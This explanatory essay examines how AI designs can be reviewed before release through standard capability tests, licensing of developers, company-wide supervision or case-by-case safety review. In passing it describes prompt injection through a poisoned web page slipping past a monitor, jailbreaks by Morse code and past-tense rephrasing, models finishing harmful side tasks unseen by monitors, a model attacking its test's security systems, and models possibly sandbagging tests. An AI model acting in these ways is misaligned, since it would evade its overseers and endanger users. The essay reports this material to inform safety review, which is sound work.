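# Can complex AI designs be reviewed by standard tests, or must each be examined individually?

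## What reviewing an AI design involves

Reviewing an AI design means judging, before anyone builds or releases a system, whether it will be safe enough in its intended use. Developers do much of this work themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law. A reviewer inside the company or in a government office can run the same tests on every system, control who may build such systems, or examine each design individually. How well each approach works depends a good deal on the nature of AI designs, which are unusual by the standards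 of older engineering.

### The written part and the learned part

An AI system's *design* is everything that determines how the system behaves: the model, the training method and data that produced it, the surrounding software, the tools and the safeguards. Much of this is ordinary engineering that a competent outsider could read and check, but the model is an exception.

Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build a model. They first collect and filter an immense body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, a program feeds the model billions or trillions of these examples and adjusts its weights when it makes mistakes. Weights are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units, and a general-purpose model has billions or trillions of them. Post-training then refines the model on narrower material, with rewards for outputs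 the developers want and penalties for those they don't. Finally, the developers join the model to other components to make a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

Engineers write the training program but not the weights, which determine what the model does with a given request. Reading the training code therefore shows how mistakes will change the model, but very little about what the model will be like after training. The goal in that code is also a poor guide because it is only a proxy for what the developers want. For example, they may train a model to predict the next word when they want a helpful and accurate assistant. Reading the weights also fails, because information is spread across many units, so researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. The techniques for doing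 so rely on large simplifying assumptions.

Chance also affects what a model learns, so running the same training program twice may produce different models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists random starting weights, random sampling of the training data and even tiny rounding differences in the hardware among the factors that shape the result.

Researchers have begun to measure how much this limits prediction. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for training datasets that look ordinary to a reader but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. Earlier researchers had found a few dozen such cases by hand or by accident. Training on insecure code had made models misbehave broadly, and training on outdated bird names had led a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century.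 The automated search found 6,575 more. Machine-learning researchers tried to predict behaviours that a sample of 64 datasets would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%, so a reviewer with AI help may do better than one without. The result probably overstates the everyday difficulty, because the search targeted datasets that would surprise people. It still matters to anyone who must approve a system before training starts, when they can read the data and the plan but have no behaviour to test.

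*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports an exception to the rule that nobody writes a model's weights. An AI coding agent wrote small modules directly into a language model's weights, under instructions that forbade the usual training methods. One module computed the value of a logical expression. A reviewer could in principle check such a module against its specification, but the exception is narrow for now because the host model learned the rest of its behaviour.

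### One agent, part by part

A hypothetical software company wants an AI agent to maintain its code. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. This one reads bug reports, edits files, runs tests and deploys the fixes. It can use two other agents, one that searches the web for documentation and one that checks code. A monitor, which is a smaller model, reads each action the agent proposes and blocks any that look harmful.

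The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into eight components: model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls, and logging. A reviewer roughly following this breakdown would examine the following in the maintenance agent.

| Part | What a reviewer could inspect | What stays open |
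|---|---|---|
| Model | Training records, weights, answers to trial requests | Behaviour on requests nobody has tried |
| Instructions and memory | The full text | Whether the model follows it |
| Tools and permissions | Every command and file within the agent's reach | Which permitted commands the model will combine, and in what order |
| Monitor | Its rules or weights, and its record on sample actions | Harmful actions that look routine |
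| Other agents | The same items again, if their makers grant access | How the agents affect one another |
| Logs | Past actions and decisions | Anything that has not happened yet |

A reviewer can assess permissions more conclusively than any other part of the design. If the agent has no credentials for the customer database, it can't delete customer records however the model behaves, short of a break-in. IMDA likewise advises companies to enforce human approval through the system where possible, because a model may disregard a limit that appears only in its instructions.

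A reviewer has to decide what counts as part of the system. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter can be counted as part of the system or as an outside control on it. Similarly, a reviewer who examines only the maintenance agent's model and one who examines the model and monitor together are judging different things, so they could reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

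### Why complexity makes review hard

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls a system complex when its operation, its failures or their effects are "difficult to comprehend without the aid of analytical methods". It calls a system conventional when its function, technology and use all closely resemble those of approved systems already in common use. A reviewer can rely heavily on precedent for a conventional system, but the maintenance agent is complex and, for now, hardly conventional.

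One difficulty is that the agent accepts any text, so its makers can test only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Bengio and colleagues note that simply rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

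Parts that behave well alone can also go wrong together. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, the search agent passes them on as documentation, and the coding agent acts on them. The resulting edit looks routine to the monitor. IMDA warns that testing each agent alone cannot predict some of the behaviour that emerges when several work together, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially. As an illustration, an agent with ten possible actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences of actions, and three such agents have a million billion possible combinations of sequences.

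Reviewing an AI design also involves the software around the model, which researchers call the scaffold or harness. This code gives the model its task, runs its tools and determines when to stop. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, concludes that such a score is a property of the harness and environment as a whole, in which the model is one of several components.

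Other studies report effects that look much smaller. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each worked through 642 tasks in three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, against 2.7% for the choice of model. These results are closer to the earlier ones than they seem. Single runs differ so much for other reasons that, with success rates near one half, a ten-point gap between two scaffolds would make up only about 1% of that variance. The type of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, and found values from 0.151 on one benchmark (with a wide margin of error) to 0.852 on another. All these figures concern skill, and dangerous behaviour may shift more or less than skill does. Still, a reviewer of the maintenance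 agent cannot simply reuse results obtained for its model inside other software.

### Product, producer or reasons

Standard tests examine the product, chiefly its outputs. The reviewer puts every system through the same procedure and obtains a *metric*, a number for comparing systems. Benchmark scores are metrics. The amount of computation used in training is also a metric because a reviewer can calculate it the same way for every model, although it measures what went into the system rather than its outputs. A regulator can then attach duties to a particular value, or threshold. With the maintenance agent, a reviewer might measure how often it breaks into a practice network and require extra safeguards above a set rate.

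An *entry gate* is a condition that a person or company must meet before being allowed to build a certain kind of system. Reviewers examine the producer, for example its staff, security or past record. Unlike a test of outputs, a gate can be applied before the agent exists. But if the gate were the only control, a company that passed could build ten quite different agents without any outsider examining any of them.

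In an *individual review*, people examine one design and judge the reasons for thinking it is safe. They would want to know why the maintenance agent's developer expects the monitor to catch a bad edit, and what happens when the search agent brings back poisoned text. The developer may answer in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence attached. Reviewers weigh test scores as part of the evidence, whereas under a pure testing regime the score determines the outcome. FAA guidance similarly attaches probabilities to equipment failures but says that they complement engineering judgement without replacing it.

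Actual procedures often fit more than one of these categories. Bengio and colleagues use the word *audit* both for a formal review of a model and for a check on whether an organisation complies with its own policies, so readers who learn that a company has passed an audit still don't know what the auditor examined.

### Two ways of being wrong

A *false pass* is a dangerous design that a review lets through, and a *false alarm* is a safe design that a review stops or delays. Stricter review usually leads to fewer false passes but more false alarms, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

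Suppose, for illustration, that 10 designs in 1,000 are dangerous. A lenient review misses 20% of the dangerous designs and wrongly stops 2% of the safe ones, giving 2 false passes and about 20 false alarms. A strict review misses 5% and wrongly stops 20%, giving an average of half a false pass and 198 false alarms. The lenient review makes far fewer mistakes in total, but the strict one avoids 1.5 false passes in exchange for about 178 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a false pass does more than about 119 times the harm of a false alarm. If only one design in 1,000 is dangerous, the break-even point rises to about 1,200 times. A mistaken refund by a customer-service agent will not do that much harm, but a design that could help someone kill thousands of people would do far more, so a reviewer who might encounter one has reason to accept a great many false alarms.

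Aviation tolerates fewer failures as the harm they cause grows. The FAA accepts a failure that causes passengers physical distress at a rate of up to roughly one in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be about as rare as one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. These limits apply to equipment, not to reviewers' mistakes, but the same principle should hold for both. The numerical limits are harder to carry over because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

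A false pass in AI can also affect many products at once. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault may surface in all of them. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. False alarms are harmful too, because they keep useful systems from people who need them, and a developer that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

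The danger of a catastrophic false pass is a reason to use whichever method lets the fewest dangerous designs through at a tolerable cost. People disagree about which method that is, so the danger alone is not a reason to prefer individual review.

### Where the three views part

Relying on standard tests means assuming that a pass reveals something about how the system will behave outside the test. Song and colleagues hold that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so how much a pass reveals is open to argument. The case for entry gates depends on whether a developer's skill predicts the safety of what it designs, or only how capable the design will be. The doubts about individual review are whether a reviewer can see enough of a complex system to judge the reasons offered, and whether reviewers can keep up with developers who keep changing their models, tools and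 safeguards.

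## The case for standard tests and thresholds

Supporters of standard tests want decisions about AI systems to rest on measurements that both a developer and its critics can make. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed that developers assess each highly capable model for dangerous abilities and let the results determine whether and how they release it. The outcomes would range from unrestricted release to no release. The paper also called for outside experts to scrutinise models, but a standard procedure would link the findings to the decision.

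Standard tests make systems comparable. The security company Irregular gave the same 226 hacking challenges to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. A reviewer could hardly have predicted that gap from the two models' design documents. Outsiders can also repeat a standard test. OpenAI recorded 55.8% for Astra on virology questions written by the non-profit SecureBio. SecureBio got 57.8% from a pre-release version, excluding questions the model refused.

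Reputation counts for little in a standard test, because famous and unknown laboratories face the same questions. Setting the passing score beforehand also makes it harder for a company that has spent heavily on a model to persuade itself that a bad result is acceptable. Once the questions exist, running them on another system costs little compared with having experts study it. In practice, developers still choose many of the questions and most of the passing scores, so some of these advantages are only partly realised.

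### From a harm to a score

A *capability test* is a standard test of what a system can do, including dangerous things. OpenAI's biology tests are a good example of using such tests as a filter, because the company published its reasoning, thresholds and results. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

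The procedure begins with a harm, which for the High level in biology is a novice creating a known biological threat with the model's help. OpenAI then had to decide which missing ability keeps novices from creating such a threat. It settled on laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge gained at the bench and the skill of working out why an experiment failed. The company calls this a hypothesis. If something else stops most novices, scores on laboratory questions will be weak evidence about the danger.

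The virology task has 322 questions, and the model earns credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one from a list of four to ten. Another 108 questions present published laboratory procedures with planted errors. The model reads about the failed result and must explain how to fix the procedure. Sixty multiple-choice questions cover obscure practical knowledge. The remaining 156 questions draw on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

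*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a system can do in a test, for example by trying different prompts, tools and scaffolds. A test with careless elicitation will underestimate the model. Testers also need to account for refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some requests about dangerous biology, and a raw score doesn't distinguish refusing to answer from not knowing the answer, so the company also reports a second score that counts every refusal as correct.

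OpenAI based its thresholds on human experts' performance. Thirty-six virologists had averaged 22.1% on the virology questions, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, so OpenAI estimated the 80th percentile at 31% and made that the threshold. It also used the 80th percentile for the two sets on faulty procedures. For the practical-knowledge set, it used the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

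| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded the one for practical knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. That put it 10 points above the threshold, and it would have been 17 points below if refusals had counted as failures. The model's real ability presumably lies somewhere between, so using the higher score is one way to build in a margin of safety. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High in biology and kept the matching safeguards, while allowing that laboratory studies might later change the finding.

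A margin can also be a rule to act when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, since a developer that waits for proof will tend to act late. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. Because of this doubt, it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, before confirming the rating on 1 September.

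### The inability argument

A low test score can justify a release through what safety researchers call an *inability argument*. If a harm requires a certain ability, and a system lacks that ability even when skilled people try hard to bring it out, then the system can't cause the harm, even if its users are malicious, its safeguards fail, or it acts against its instructions. Reviewers don't have to understand the design, which is a major advantage when even the developers can't interpret the weights.

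Showing that an AI system can't cause a particular harm rules out only that harm. If a maintenance agent can't break into a practice network with the best tools its testers can supply, a reviewer doesn't need to ask whether its monitor would notice a break-in. But the agent could still wreck the company's software with ordinary commands.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on this reasoning for the worst biological dangers. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise. In its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its safety findings, Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but found that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic therefore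 depends on safeguards to block dangerous requests about known weapons, and largely on the model's inability to help with new ones. It has left some margin here too, because Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than the company's weaker models, with limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about Astra and the Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts create new threats. In one test, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and must predict the rest. This is easier than designing something new from scratch, so a model that does badly at it will probably do badly at the harder task. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. It also fell short on the three other current tests for this level. The inference seems reasonable, but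 where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement. OpenAI based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that it was difficult to set.

A deeper weakness is that the argument depends on an upper limit to what the system can do, while a test establishes only a lower limit. OpenAI acknowledges that further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability than its testers saw. The margin has to cover the difference between what testers saw and what the system can do, and there is no agreed way to calculate it. That difference would be larger still if a model detected a test and performed below its ability.

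Developers can also extend the argument from one model to another, since a weaker model should lack any ability that a stronger one lacks. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 of dangerous skill at AI research because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. For the biological risks of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, Anthropic made testing much cheaper by using only automated tests and skipping the trials with human experts and participants that it runs on leading models.

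The comparison assumes that models can be ranked on one scale, which is only roughly true. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still cleared it because it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to complete longer research tasks. That decision was probably right, but Anthropic had to consider what the tasks involved, because the ranking alone would not have been enough to decide.

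Anthropic also points out that a weaker model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend. The company tested whether models could complete a harmful side task without being caught by a monitor that could not read their reasoning. On one test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku's rate was low partly because it often declined to try. A model that declines today may not decline in other circumstances, so refusals can't support an inability argument the way failed attempts can.

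### Above the threshold

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the general goal.

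Standard tests provided part of OpenAI's evidence for this finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it had memorized. So OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. On that set, Astra did much better than Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

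Experts then had Astra try to attack a browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In its own trials, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Somebody therefore had to decide what "hardened" and "many" mean in OpenAI's conditions, which no test score could determine. A supporter of testing can fairly answer that the standard tests had already served their purpose by showing where the expensive expert work was needed.

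Once a model is capable of something dangerous, safety depends on whether it will do it, and on whether anyone can make it do so or stop it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for Sol. In another test, the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are also standard tests, but they measure tendencies only under the conditions tried. Even at a 91.5% refusal rate, other safeguards, such as classifiers that block misuse and monitors that can halt a task, must handle about one request in twelve. To judge whether those safeguards will be effective, a reviewer has to examine how they work and what might defeat them.

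The limits of capability tests are especially clear when a developer sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A capability test of the underlying model would give these two different designs the same score, because it would not measure the safeguards that make Fable 5.1 safer to release to the public.

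### What a filter saves

Someone who accepts these limits can still favour testing as a first stage, with close examination reserved for designs that exceed a threshold. Suppose that 1 design in 100 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous designs and 10% of safe ones. Per 100 designs, the test will flag an average of 0.9 dangerous ones and 9.9 safe ones, so about 11 will need close examination instead of all 100.

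About 1 in 12 of the flagged designs is dangerous (0.9 divided by 10.8), so most of the designs that examiners review will turn out to be safe. A dangerous design has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. For a design picked at random, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 900. That is a real gain, though perhaps not enough where a single false pass could kill thousands of people.

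Whether the filter makes the whole process safer depends on the examiners. Suppose they catch 80% of the dangerous designs they examine, whether or not the test would flag them. The two stages together then catch 72%, because the test flags 90% of dangerous designs and the examiners catch 80% of those. Examining all 100 designs with the same care would catch 80%, but the same staff would have only about a ninth of the time for each. If haste lowered their success rate below 72%, using the filter would be safer as well as cheaper.

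The saving also depends on most designs passing. If 60 of the 100 were dangerous, the same test would flag 58 and save much less work. Anthropic may have reached this point with its lower biological threshold. It treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even the small Haiku 5.5 as CB-1, so that threshold no longer separates its newest models. The lower threshold still determines which safeguards they need, but only the higher one can single out a model for special treatment.

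### Training computation as a first cut

Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, so a regulator who wants to act before training starts needs a metric that is available earlier. The usual candidate is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model. Engineers often estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six. For example, a model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ operations. The estimate doesn't require testers to draw out the model's abilities, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming.

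Training compute is also the crudest metric, since it measures only what goes into a model. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had shown 10²⁶ to be the point where models become dangerous. The bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

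Their main objection is based on OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, and coding skill carries over to hacking. Yet o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

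These models also drew much of their ability from inference computation, the work a model does while it answers. The same weights do better on many tasks with more inference computation, so the amount of computation used in training can't reflect how capable the system will be in use. For example, Astra's attack on the browser took 29 hours, with up to 64 subordinate agents available, and nobody could have predicted that from the training total.

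Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the total is becoming hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the work of a model that writes training material for another, and whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, its training has no clear end. American states might answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are nowhere near the most advanced.

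Supporters reply that computation should be used only to select systems for closer study. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed it as an initial way to find models that could have dangerous abilities, and had already noted that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they doubt that this one will stay good enough. They also grant that nobody has devised a better one based on a property of the model.

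The reply largely answers the worry about covering too much, because the developer of a harmless model above the line faces only a round of tests and perhaps some delay. It helps much less with o1-mini, since a model below the line is never tested. If, for illustration, a computation threshold picked up 90% of dangerous designs and a capability test then caught 90% of those, 19% would escape, compared with 10% if every design were tested. A regulator could recover most of that loss by also running cheap automated tests on small models, much as Anthropic did with Haiku 5.5, but computation would then no longer determine which models are tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan would select by developer instead. The rules would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research each year, and a small model like o1-mini would be covered because of who made it.

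## The case for controlling who may build

A regulator that selects systems by their developer shifts its attention from the design to the company. It could go further and decide who may build advanced AI at all. Developers alter their models every few weeks, while their staff, security and management change more slowly.

### Permission and supervision

Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, describes licensing as rules that limit a service to the individuals or organisations that meet the state's criteria. Professionals need a licence to practise but not a certificate, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Certification is therefore a weaker control, which gives buyers information but leaves the choice to them.

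If AI engineers were licensed individually, as doctors are, only qualified engineers could approve certain systems for training or release. They would have a personal reason to resist a dangerous plan, since a licensing board could end their careers whatever their employer wanted. But a large team builds each leading model, so lawmakers would have to decide whose approval counts. A licensing exam would also need an agreed body of knowledge, and researchers don't yet agree on what makes an advanced AI design safe.

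Proposals for AI have focused more on companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) sketches how company licences could cover each stage of a model's life. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the model to customers. The first two licences control who may build. The third is partly a review of the design, because OpenAI would have to show that the model behaves safely and someone would have to examine the model to check.

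*Entity-based regulation* applies rules to a developer as an organisation, not to a particular model or use. A company that meets the criteria has duties, such as reporting its safety test results, but doesn't need permission to start or continue building. This is supervision rather than control over entry, although a legislature could combine the two. The arguments for and against supervising companies differ from those for and against barring entry.

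### When buyers can't judge quality

Economists have an argument for minimum standards that doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland considered markets in which only the sellers know the quality of what they offer. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers, whose costs are highest, earn too little and leave. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave.

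A simple version of the model spreads quality, *q*, evenly between 0 and 1. *R(q)* is what a seller of quality *q* must earn to stay in the market. The price, *p*, depends on average quality and on the quantity for sale. If sellers stay up to some quality *q\**, the average is *q\**/2, and the market settles where

*R(q\*) = p(q\*/2, q\*)*

The best remaining seller has quality *q\** but receives a price based on the average quality, *q\*/2*. A minimum standard *L* removes every seller below it, which raises the average to *(q\* + L)/2* and cuts the quantity to *q\* − L*. Both changes raise the price, so better sellers can afford to stay.

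Suppose five AI developers each offer one system, with qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each system costs its developer $1,000 per point of quality, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay 1.4 times that cost. Since buyers can't see it, they pay 1.4 times the average cost of the systems on sale. Assume for simplicity that scarcity doesn't affect the price. At first the price is $84,000, so the developer of the best system loses money and leaves. The price then falls to $70,000, and the developer of the next best system leaves. At the new price of $56,000, the third leaves too, and only the two worst systems remain.

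| Minimum quality | Systems still on sale | Price | Total gain (value minus cost) | Profit on the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40 | 42 | 24 | Not on sale |
| 40 | 40, 60, 80 | 84 | 72 | Not on sale |
| 60 | 60, 80, 100 | 112 | 96 | 12 |
| 80 | 80, 100 | 126 | 72 | 26 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 40 | 40 |

A minimum of 60 quadruples the gain. A higher minimum excludes systems that were worth buying, but the developer of the best system earns more with every increase and would prefer one that excludes all competitors. Leland similarly found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because scarcity lets those who pass charge more, and buyers bear the loss.

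Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agreed that hidden quality generally causes problems but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. Leland's case for a standard can fail if opportunity costs fall with quality instead of rising. For example, if the most skilled developers could also make safe systems most cheaply, careless ones might leave the market first even without a regulator.

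Experience with licensing ordinary professions is also mixed. Svorny calls its effect on the quality people receive ambiguous, despite its supporters' claims. One plausible reason is that licensing raises prices, so some customers go without or use an unlicensed substitute. A review of occupational licensing for the FTC estimated that one set of rules, on dentists' use of assistants, cost consumers about $700 million.

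Leland's argument for licensing applies only partly to AI. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, licensing does most good when buyers care a lot about quality, when they keep buying as prices rise, and when quality is cheap to provide. Preventing dangerous behaviour in an AI model is not cheap. Leland also assumes that buyers would pay for quality if they could see it, but a company whose AI agent works well may not pay extra to stop the same model from helping a stranger make a weapon. A minimum standard could be justified in that case even if buyers were fully informed, because the victims have no part in the sale.

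For the same reason, a standard that would be too high in Leland's market could be right for a dangerous technology, if it requires more safety. But an industry might instead require more paperwork or a minimum size.

### Licences and incumbents

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. He calls a licence "an act of exclusion". Governments set conditions on broadcast licences to encourage competition, fairness and diverse voices, but the industry gradually persuaded them to weaken or drop those conditions. Protection from rivals gave licence holders economic power, which they turned into political power. Wheeler expects the same from AI licences. He would instead set standards for the effects of AI and have a new agency enforce them on every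 provider, much as the FCC checks a talking toy's radio emissions regardless of how the toy works.

His comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect. The FCC has to ration licences because radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, but an AI regulator could license every company that qualified. That would remove the most direct source of monopoly, though the cost of qualifying would still be a greater burden for a small company than for Microsoft.

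Concentration might also make AI less safe. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, warn that attackers could then exploit a single flaw in thousands of applications at once. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone whom the model misjudges may get no interviews anywhere. Both are *common-cause failures*, in which several designs fail together for the same reason. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer a mix of academics, companies and non-profits to build and evaluate leading models.

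Defenders of licensing can reply that the cost of frontier AI has already concentrated the industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A licence would exclude few companies that could afford to compete, though it might make it harder for new ones to enter.

Voluntary certification would not stop anyone from building AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified companies would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This gives established companies with a lot to lose in court a real incentive to take part, but a reckless developer could go without the certificate.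 That matters much more if its system could kill thousands of people than if it would only disappoint customers.

### Supervising the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the case for entity-based regulation of the largest developers, partly because models change so often. In his earlier paper, Ball noted that companies adjust the weights of their models almost weekly, sometimes without an announcement. They also combine existing models and put them into new scaffolds. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, somebody has to define "new". A broad definition would require a report for every small adjustment, while a narrow one could miss an important change.

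A law that regulated companies could avoid defining where one model ends and another begins. Developers would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency they had found in any model they were training, storing or using. Between reports, they would disclose any decision likely to add substantially to capability or risk, whether they called it a new model, an update or a change of scaffold. Judging which decisions are important enough to disclose would still be difficult.

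Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can rarely do anything that makes it more dangerous, so it makes sense for regulators to approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI services resemble the bank's products, because users' safety depends on whether the developer keeps watching for new attacks and repairing weaknesses. A model with published weights is closer to a drug in this respect, however, because its developer can't repair the copies other people hold.

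Some of the dangers they describe don't come from a model, so a reviewer could examine every model a company had released without finding them. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method and use it to build its own models. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Managers might secretly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things.

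Other dangers come from combining models. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public data about creating biological threats, and a much weaker model that knows some of that data. Testing each model separately would find either the skill or the knowledge but not both, yet together the models could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone. A supervisor with a view of all the developer's models, and of who can use each one, would be more likely to notice that risk.

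The example shows that reviewing models separately isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the law must select companies by size. A reviewer of the agent could also ask which other models it can reach. The company-wide approach works better when nobody has yet connected the two models, since a reviewer of either one would have little reason to consider the other.

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for a spending trigger, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow company spending more easily than changes in training methods, and the trigger doesn't cover small companies. Some American states have since adopted triggers based on revenue. A spending trigger also avoids a bad incentive. If duties began only when a developer found a dangerous property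 in its model, the developer would have a reason not to look.

Adding up a company's spending is simpler than deciding which spending to include. The sample text covers work aimed at models that can solve problems across many fields with reasoning comparable to a typical person's, and a company could argue that a given project has a narrower aim. No one has shown that AI becomes dangerous at $1 billion of spending or at 10²⁶ operations. The better defence of the $1 billion figure is that it will stay useful for longer than a threshold based on operations, and that supervision is for now mainly a way to learn about the risks.

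A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example by asking who controls them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be unusually obvious because the industry has so few leading firms, which seems right.

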